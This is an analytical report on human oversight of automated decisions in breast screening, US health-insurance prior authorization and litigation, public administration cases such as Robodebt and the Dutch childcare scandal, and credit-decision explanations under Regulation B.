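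The main reason to require a human reader is that the software may change or break. The Norwegian figures come from old scans in one country, in a sample with many more cancers than normal. A faulty update or a new X-ray machine could cause the software to give low scores to visible tumours. With no reader, thousands of women might get a false all-clear before interval cancers revealed the fault. A radiologist would probably notice some obvious tumours much sooner. Without a reader, an EU hospital would also have to meet the GDPR's conditions for solely automated decisions.

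However, having a radiologist read every scan is an expensive way to detect such a fault. The hospital could track the distribution of scores daily, since a sudden rise in low scores would be a warning. It could also mix a random sample of cleared scans into the radiologists' ordinary work without showing them the scores. After every update, radiologists could go back to reading every scan until the new version had passed a test.

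MASAI kept at least one reader for every scan and still cut the workload by 44%. If the Norwegian proportions applied, letting software clear scans with a score of 1 without a reader would raise the saving to about 56%. That extra saving does not justify removing the last reader in a programme with enough radiologists, at least until a trial has tested the change on women who attend screening now. Where radiologists are so scarce that women wait months for a result or get no screening, letting software clear the lowest-scoring scans could well find more cancers overall.

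## Reviewing AI-assisted refusals to pay for care

When an American health insurer uses software to help decide whether to pay for a treatment, the reviewer works for the insurer, which saves money by refusing, whereas a radiologist who checks software works for the hospital that treats the patient.

Under prior authorization, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. The doctor's office sends the patient's records, and the insurer decides whether the plan covers the treatment and whether the patient needs it (medical necessity). Software can compare the request with the plan's criteria, approve it, or pass it to a clinician with a recommendation. Some tools also predict how many days of care a patient will need, which gives the insurer a date to stop paying. Insurers run similar checks on bills after treatment. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan,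 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, most of them for prior authorization and related reviews.

### Who may refuse

Many people on Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover under federal rules. Since 2024 these insurers have had to judge medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, including medical history and the doctor's recommendations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says a plan may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end someone's care on the prediction alone. A physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

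California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions.

Other states have followed. Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets AI take part in decisions, but an insurer can't refuse to pay until a qualified person has carried out a review involving a clinical peer. The AI may not supersede the peer's judgement. According to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), the law does not require insurers to disclose that they use AI. Arizona's 2025 law is more specific about the review, requiring a medical director to exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

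State laws do not protect everyone with private insurance. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. States can still regulate the insurance that an employer buys, but not a self-insured plan, in which the employer pays claims with its own money and often hires an insurer just to process them. An employee in California may therefore have a card from a large insurer yet no protection from SB 1120. Federal rules require such a plan to consult a suitable health professional when someone appeals a refusal that was made on medical grounds. But an employee who wins in court can usually recover only the benefit, not compensation for harm caused by the delay.

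Monahan supports law professor Jennifer Oliva's proposal for getting around this. States would regulate the software as a product, much as the FDA regulates risky medical devices, and vendors would have to validate it before any plan could use it. ERISA has never displaced general product-safety law, so the rule might also reach self-insured plans, though Oliva concedes that courts could disagree. She expects the rule to cover Medicare Advantage in any case, but that may be optimistic because federal Medicare law also overrides many state rules.

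### Why software may approve but not refuse

Insurers argue that automation shortens waits. *FairCare Verification* (2026), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, also cites consistency and fraud detection in favour of these tools, but says that proponents often assert the gains without independent validation. Shorter waits are at least plausible for approvals. According to figures collected by Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023, approving about 94% and refusing 3.2 million. Software that recognised the simple cases could therefore give many patients an immediate answer.

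Allowing software to approve but not refuse keeps most of that benefit. Insurers already have a reason to look for wrong approvals, because they lose money on them, but a wrong refusal saves the insurer money and harms a patient who may be too ill to object. Under this rule, clinicians review the cases where the insurer has the least incentive to find its own errors.

The rule has drawbacks. Wrong approvals can harm patients too, since an unnecessary back operation carries risks, and other members pay for it through their premiums. Software can also influence refusals without issuing them. If it approves the easy requests and labels the rest "criteria not met", the clinician sees only requests the software has already marked as failing. Clicking "refuse" on each one might satisfy a law that only requires a clinician to make the decision. Arizona's wording is better because it also covers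 how the clinician makes it.

### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026. CMS then started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in six states, for services such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed after treatment but before Medicare pays. Technology companies use AI to help review the requests.

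*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that a clinician must review every refusal, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also ties pay to quality scores, but a low score cuts payments by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued to obtain.

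CMS says that licensed clinicians decide all recommendations for non-payment, using "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures". EFF doubts that the clinicians have enough time and authority to override the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). These statements do not establish how the reviews work in practice.

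Some evidence suggests that human reviewers change outcomes. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine describes a Washington Post analysis of requests in Texas, where 62% were approved initially and 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first. EFF contrasts the Texas figures with Medicare Advantage's 92% approval rate, but this comparison is weak because CMS chose the WISeR services for being prone to waste.

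The records show worse problems with speed and administration. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. CMS wrote to it about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. That defeats the purpose of the programme, but patients are better off when a failing system approves requests rather than refuses them.

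In the first six months of WISeR, Medicare's prior-authorization pilot, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer of the targeted steroid injections and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services than trends elsewhere would predict, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that services outside the programme showed no significant change. This makes WISeR the likely cause of the drop. The researchers could not tell whether patients needed the care they missed. The study also can't isolate the effect of AI, because doctors might have ordered fewer injections under a purely human approval process too.

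Congress may still end the WISeR pilot. A House committee approved a bill in June that would cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December.

### Cigna and the one-second review

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks whether Cigna accepts a treatment for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors could then refuse the mismatched claims in batches.

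At that speed, reviewing 300,000 refusals takes 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. The difference gives an insurer a strong financial reason to keep reviews short.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse it of using PxDx to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna calls the lawsuit baseless and says only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. Cigna has also described PxDx as simple code-matching with no AI, applied after patients have been treated.

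That reply may be accurate, but it does not answer the complaint about review. If PxDx only matches codes, somebody at Cigna made the important decision when listing the acceptable diagnoses. A reviewing doctor can't assess an unusual patient in 1.2 seconds, so her signature adds almost nothing to that list. If the mismatch is a typing error in a code, no medical judgement is needed, and a clerk could ask the treating doctor's office to correct it.

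The judge narrowed the case by rejecting some claims as too late and holding that three plaintiffs could not claim that PxDx had refused their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients can easily be wrong about whether PxDx was behind a refusal, because the letter need not name the software used. Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026. Under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides would argue until March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs may represent a wider class of patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

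### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million other patients.

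The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the prediction in place of doctors' judgement. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called the tool a guide to the help a patient may need and said that coverage depends on CMS criteria and the member's plan.

A prediction meant only as a guide can still determine the outcome if staff have to follow it. The health news outlet STAT reported an internal goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours either way. If the goal applied only to averages, staff would still have had to offset each longer stay with a shorter one. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is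 right, the reviewers were not free to depart from the tool, whatever their formal authority.

The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer that promises human review can therefore be sued over whether that review took place, even where state insurance law does not apply.

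The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, because the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes in the same period. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. According to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still disputing in August 2026 whether the company could add a new defence.

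### What the appeal figures show

In 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 380,000 of the roughly 3.2 million Medicare Advantage refusals, or 12%. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed, over 300,000 in total.

These figures are strong evidence that insurers refuse many requests they should end up approving. They do not give the error rate for all refusals, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. The error rate would be about 10% if every unchallenged refusal was right, and more than 80% if unchallenged refusals were as weak as the appealed ones. A reversal also doesn't prove that the reviewer made a mistake, since the doctor may have sent in a missing test result with the appeal.

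The figures are even weaker evidence about AI, because they do not separate refusals that involved software from those that did not. High reversal rates also predate these disputes. The US health department's inspector general found in 2018 that Medicare Advantage insurers had reversed about 75% of appealed refusals between 2014 and 2016.

The widely quoted "90% error rate" of nH Predict has the same weakness in a more extreme form. The lawsuit alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 refusals were correct.

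Rare appeals also weaken the financial safeguard in WISeR. If patients in WISeR appealed and won as often as those in Medicare Advantage, a company would keep its payment for about 90% of its refusals.

### What a regulator could check

An insurer can truthfully report that a clinician signed every refusal, so a regulator needs records of what the clinician did.

| Check | Records to request | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
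|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per file | Times at which the reviewer opened the records and decided | Refusals seconds apart, with no records opened | Duplicate bills or coding errors |
| Reviewer's specialty | Each reviewer's licence and field, matched to the treatment | An eye doctor refusing spinal surgery | The plan excludes the treatment for everyone |
| Refusal rate | Monthly rates for each service, before and after the tool arrived | A sudden rise when the tool arrived | New coverage rules or a different mix of patients |
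| Results on appeal | Appeals, reversals and the reason for each reversal | Reversals based on records the insurer already had | New medical evidence |

The Minnesota court's order is a useful model for further requests. UnitedHealth must hand over material on how nH Predict works, the savings it expected, staff training and the work of its internal AI review board. It must also produce performance evaluations and pay records for the staff who recommend how much care to cover, going back to November 2017, before it used the tool. These could show whether disagreeing with the prediction hurt someone's career. The court did not require the source code or the underlying data. A regulator might still need both to find out why the tool predicts too few days of care for particular patients.

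A regulator could also have independent specialists re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. The specialists would see only the records the insurer had at the time, and not the software's recommendation. This is the most direct way to learn how many unappealed refusals were wrong.

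## Overseeing AI in public administration

UnitedHealth's patients can sue over human review because the company's plan documents promised it. A public body owes people certain duties even if it has promised nothing, because it uses powers that a legislature gave it for particular purposes. Courts developed many of these duties long before modern AI, and the duties apply to a crude formula as much as to machine learning. They also apply when an official is meaningfully involved in a decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's Articles 22A to 22D mostly do not.

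### Reasons, a hearing and a real decision

English judges who review an official decision ask whether the official followed a fair procedure, stayed within her powers and reached a conclusion that a reasonable official could reach, but not usually whether the decision was right. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, examines how the use of AI could breach these requirements.

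English law has no general duty to give reasons, but some statutes impose one and courts add one where fairness requires it. In one case the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who fixed a prisoner's minimum term had to show "how his mind is working". An official who followed an opaque model may have little reasoning to show. She might write her reasons afterwards, but courts distrust reasons given only after a decision is challenged. Sales would give automated systems a little more leeway because they often cannot produce reasons when the decision is made, but he still wants judges to be careful with late reasons, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the output herself.

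People must also have a chance to put their case, sometimes in person. A hearing can bring out facts missing from the file. Sales adds that there is value in being listened to by another person, which a claimant doesn't get if only software reads her documents.

If Parliament gives a decision to a particular official, she has to make it herself. She breaks this rule if she hands the decision to someone else, or if she applies a policy so rigidly that she never considers the individual case. A caseworker who accepts every fraud flag arguably does both. The EDPS gives the example of Durham police, who began using a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

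Sales suggests that officials with discretion may be able to use AI only as an aid, for example to flag issues for a person to examine. They would need to show that they exercise real oversight, have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data. These requirements are close to the ICO's test of meaningful involvement, so an office can design one review to satisfy both.

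These duties are difficult to enforce because judicial review relies on written evidence, and judges rarely order disclosure or hear witnesses. A claimant who suspects a faulty model may need its design documents and an expert to interpret them, usually within a three-month time limit. Sales expects courts to admit more of this evidence, at some expense. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, has taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector, according to Local Government Lawyer.

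### Must an official ask how good the system is?

In 1976 the House of Lords ruled on a dispute over selective grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had abandoned its predecessor's plan to replace them with comprehensives. It had to select pupils before the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

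The minister lost. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

A caseworker who stops a benefit because a model recommends it may know that the model flagged the claim, but not whether a flag is good evidence of fraud. Huq argues that the *Tameside* duty therefore applies to AI recommendations. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. An office that stops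 payments mainly because of the model's flags would need to know how often those flags are wrong among its own claimants. It could inquire much less if it used the model only to decide which letters to open first.

The duty to inquire is limited. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that what to inquire into is mainly the authority's decision. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

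The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at stake. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once officials depend on it. His version would be easier for a court to adopt because it leaves the threshold unchanged, but it might catch only authorities that made almost no inquiries. A council that accepted the vendor's accuracy figure without testing the model could well pass Huq's test but fail Craig's.

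Judges may not accept Huq's argument about what the law requires. Still, the law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in local decision making*, gives councils a similar warning about inputs whose origin or quality they cannot explain. Compliance need not burden each caseworker, because the duty falls on the authority. The authority can test the model once, record the results and repeat the test after updates.

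### Canada, the United States and public registers

Governments have also written rules for their own use of these systems. Canada requires more human involvement in decisions with a greater likely impact, and the US federal government requires safeguards for AI it classes as high-impact. Several countries publish lists of the systems they use.

| | Canada's directive | US federal memo | Public registers |
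|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Systems that public bodies report |
| Human role | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Oversight and intervention, with trained staff | None required by the register itself |
| Easiest way to avoid it | Score the system at a lower level | Classify the use as not high-impact | Leave the system out |

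Canada's rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019. A department first completes the questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers place the system at one of four levels, from level I, for decisions that have little effect and are easy to reverse, to level IV, for decisions with very serious, irreversible effects.

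In the 2023 version of the directive, systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process and a person must make the final decision. A level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers more software than the EU's AI Act does. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers simple rule-based programs and tools that only give an officer a score or summary, but not software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. The Canada Revenue Agency is also exempt, which is a large gap given how many people a tax authority deals with.

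The impact levels can also let many small errors go unchecked. The effects of a wrong demand for a few hundred dollars may be reversible and short-lived for each recipient, so a department could plausibly put the system at level II and let it send 100,000 demands without anyone checking them. Even at level III, the human "final decision" can be a single click. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a partial remedy, requiring departments to record complaints and overrides and use them to find faults. The amendments that followed in June 2025 aimed to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

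The American rules come from an April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety (quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*). A use can qualify whether or not a person oversees it. But an agency can argue that its use doesn't qualify because the output is only one factor among several, which would not work in Canada.

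*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. Agencies must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and consult the public. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must publish the waiver.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified their uses or were still finishing, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some of the reclassifications may have been correct, but an agency that reclassifies a system no longer has to follow any of the seven practices for it. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job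 applicants probably isn't high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026).

Agencies also need people to oversee AI. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the Department of Agriculture who said cuts had made human oversight untenable. Meanwhile, states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building their own frameworks, which include human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) warns that such rules can put a person in the process without ensuring that they exercise judgement. In Spatola's research, people who got direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time, and then missed even obvious errors when it began to give wrong guidance.

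### How complete are the registers?

A register is supposed to let journalists, lawyers and affected people find out which systems a public body uses. But the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights.

British government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The number of tools that should have records is unknown, so the compliance rate cannot be calculated. The committee's main recommendations include better compliance with these rules, as Sanchez-Graells notes in *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons*.

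The Netherlands has a better measure because its Court of Audit asked government organisations directly. In 2024 they reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the public register. The entries can still be informative. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the Dutch register includes municipal systems and 13 entries on policing, and that it lists the specific data a system uses.

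Under the AI Act, providers will have to register most Annex III high-risk systems in an EU database. Public authorities will also have to register their use of these systems, but private banks will not. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public. It is too early to judge how complete the database is because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

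Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, as an early version for consultation. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may use no AI, but officials compiled the register from existing documents, so it could easily have missed systems.

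The register entries leave out much of the information needed to judge oversight. Das and colleagues found that they rarely mention how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures, and about a quarter do not specify their data. Many describe a system's speed or convenience without mentioning that it can be wrong. Scassa suggests adding whether a person oversees the system and at what point. Adding how often that person overrides it would also be useful, because an entry that lists only a "human in the loop" would have made most of the failures below look properly supervised.

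Published documents help only if people can find them. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but Region (2026), a news site, reports that many are hard to find and some contain little detail.

### Robodebt removed the check that mattered

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing their yearly income from tax records by 26. However, benefits depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

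Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was unemployed, and she receives a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to.

Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt moved that work to the recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. If they didn't, the software used the average. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Any later staff approval was of little use, because the figure they saw was based on an average and nobody had collected the recipient's actual earnings. In Lord Diplock's terms, the department had not taken reasonable steps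 to get the information it needed.

The scheme wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and a royal commission later found that lawyers had advised officials of this in 2014. More careful officers might have spared many recipients, but the fault lay in a rule that senior people had chosen. The Canadian directive would probably have covered the scheme, since averaging replaced an officer's judgement and no statute prescribed it. The AI Act might not have covered it, because the software only followed a rule that people had written.

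### Flags without reasons in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. A claim received a higher risk score if the parent did not have Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand, but according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, they received no information about why a claim had scored highly.

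An official in that position can't tell whether a flag is based on a suspicious invoice or on the parent's nationality. She knows only that the system has flagged the family as a risk, which gives her a reason to search for faults. She is also unlikely to notice that the model keeps flagging foreigners, because she could see what the flags have in common only by keeping her own records.

Under a rigid reading of the law, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost parents the whole year's benefit, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. They often couldn't find out what they had done wrong. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

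Explaining the flags would have exposed the use of nationality much sooner, but it would not have prevented the whole scandal. Officials also pursued groups of parents on their own suspicions. Courts accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until 2019, and a reviewer with a perfect explanation would still have been applying that disproportionate rule.

### Overrides in Poland

From 2014, Polish employment advisers interviewed each job seeker and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned the person one of three support profiles. The advisers could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

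The advisers very likely missed most of the profile's errors. If the profile was wrong for 10% of people, they caught fewer than 6% of the errors, even if every override was right. They could have caught half only if the profile was wrong for little more than 1% of people, and a short questionnaire is very unlikely to predict someone's chances of finding work that well. A very accurate system would need few overrides, but the workloads and managers' discouragement described earlier more likely explain why overrides were rare.

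Job seekers in Poland had no effective way to contest their profiles, so they couldn't correct what the advisers missed. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify which personal data the profiling used. The government abandoned the profiling system in 2019.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records to predict whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

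For part of that time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), calculating the correct scores and comparing them with the ones screeners saw. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, so they must have been responding to other information about the child.

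*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of a county's child welfare screening decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm's scores alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the difference was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they knew the model handled badly.

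| System | Could the reviewer see more than the system? | Could she depart from it in practice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No, nobody collected the fortnightly income | Rarely | At least A$1.7 billion in wrongful claims |
| Dutch risk model | Yes, but not the reasons for the flag | Yes, but with little to go on | Officials missed the bias against foreigners |
| Polish profiling | Yes, she had interviewed the person | Rarely | Overrides in 0.58% of cases |
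| Allegheny screening | Yes, she had the caller's account | Yes, with approval for the highest scores | Racial gap of 9 points instead of 20 |

The caller's account seems to explain much of this. The model did not use the allegation, so a screener who heard that a toddler was alone in a flat knew something important that the score left out. But Polish advisers had also spoken to the person being profiled, and they still almost never changed a profile. Extra information apparently helps only if the organisation treats departing from the system's output as a normal part of the job, as Allegheny did for most scores.

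These findings count against the broadest version of Green's claim that people cannot oversee government algorithms, but not against his demand for evidence before adoption. However, a smaller racial gap does not prove that decisions improved, and the effects on accuracy in the 2022 study were less clear. The model predicts removal from home, a decision by the authorities that may itself reflect past bias. Neither study shows that families were better off with the tool than without it.

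### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid another benefits scandal. Its Smart Check model was meant to replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Human investigators would still have examined every application it flagged. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published a detailed account of the project, after the city gave them unusual access.

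The city followed most of the advice experts give. It chose a model whose workings people can read, limited it to 15 characteristics and excluded nationality and gender. It brought in outside advisers and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who opposed the project. It also tested for bias before launch and found that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers then adjusted the weight of cases in the training data until the errors were more evenly spread.

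In 2023 the city tested the model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped the model late that year.

Investigators could not have fixed this fault through careful review. They might have cleared everyone who was wrongly flagged, but only after an intrusive investigation, which was the harm the city wanted to distribute fairly. The city found the fault by comparing error rates between groups in live use, and the discovery mattered because officials were willing to abandon a project they had spent years on.

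One pilot with a modest number of applicants cannot establish that fair welfare models are impossible. Some of the new bias may have been due to chance, or to differences between current applicants and those in the old data. Dropping the model did not make the selection fair. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and unless Amsterdam measures their errors in the same way, it won't know whether their choices are any fairer to migrants, women and Dutch nationals than Smart Check's were.

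## Overseeing credit and insurance decisions

American lenders have had to give reasons to applicants they refuse since 1976, so credit is the field with the longest experience of explaining a formula's output.

### Reasons from a scorecard

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after it receives a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she missed the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The regulation's official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

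The reasons a lender gives must match the factors it actually scored. If the age of a car counted against an applicant for a loan to buy it, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car's age has to do with repayment. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

The commentary allows a lender using a scorecard to choose the reasons in two ways. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen average. The invented scorecard below has a pass mark of 200.

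| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 70 | 80 | 10 | 75 | 5 |
| Card balances | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 55 | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| Recent applications | 40 | 45 | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 160 | 230 | 70 | 205 | 45 |

The applicant's main problem is her short credit history if she is compared with all applicants, and her card balances if she is compared with people who barely passed. Only time can fix the first, but she can pay down the balances. The second comparison is more useful to her because it shows what separates her from approval. A letter with two reasons would name both factors under either method, though in a different order. On a scorecard with 15 factors, one of them could drop out of the letter.

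### Reasons from a machine-learning model

A model with hundreds of interacting features does not assign each feature a fixed number of points, so the lender usually estimates how much each one contributed, for example with Shapley values, and discards those that helped the applicant. It then groups the rest into reasons a person can understand and reports the ones that counted most against the applicant.

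The choice of baseline can change the main reason, as it did for the applicant with large debts in the earlier Shapley example. Grouping features can change it too. Suppose a short credit history lowers an applicant's score by 12 points, while five features about her card balances lower it by 6 points each. If the lender ranks every feature separately, her credit history comes first. If it groups the five balance features, they lower her score by 30 points in total and come first. The lender could honestly give either main reason in its letter, but she would know to pay down her cards only if it cited her balances.

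A more serious fault arises when the lender translates the model's features into the standard phrases on a sample form. A model may lower an applicant's score because of the kind of shops she uses, which no standard phrase describes. The lender may then choose the closest phrase, and the applicant will try to fix a problem she doesn't have.

FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on consumer lending models. Only some tools reliably identified the features behind a refusal, and no tool did best on every test. A lender that buys such a tool therefore has to test it on its own model, for instance by checking that changing the features the tool names moves the score more than changing other features does.

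### Do the federal circulars still stand?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, addressed these problems in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for a decision even when they use complex algorithms. They could not use a model for that decision if it was too opaque for them to give accurate reasons. The circular also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to validate them.

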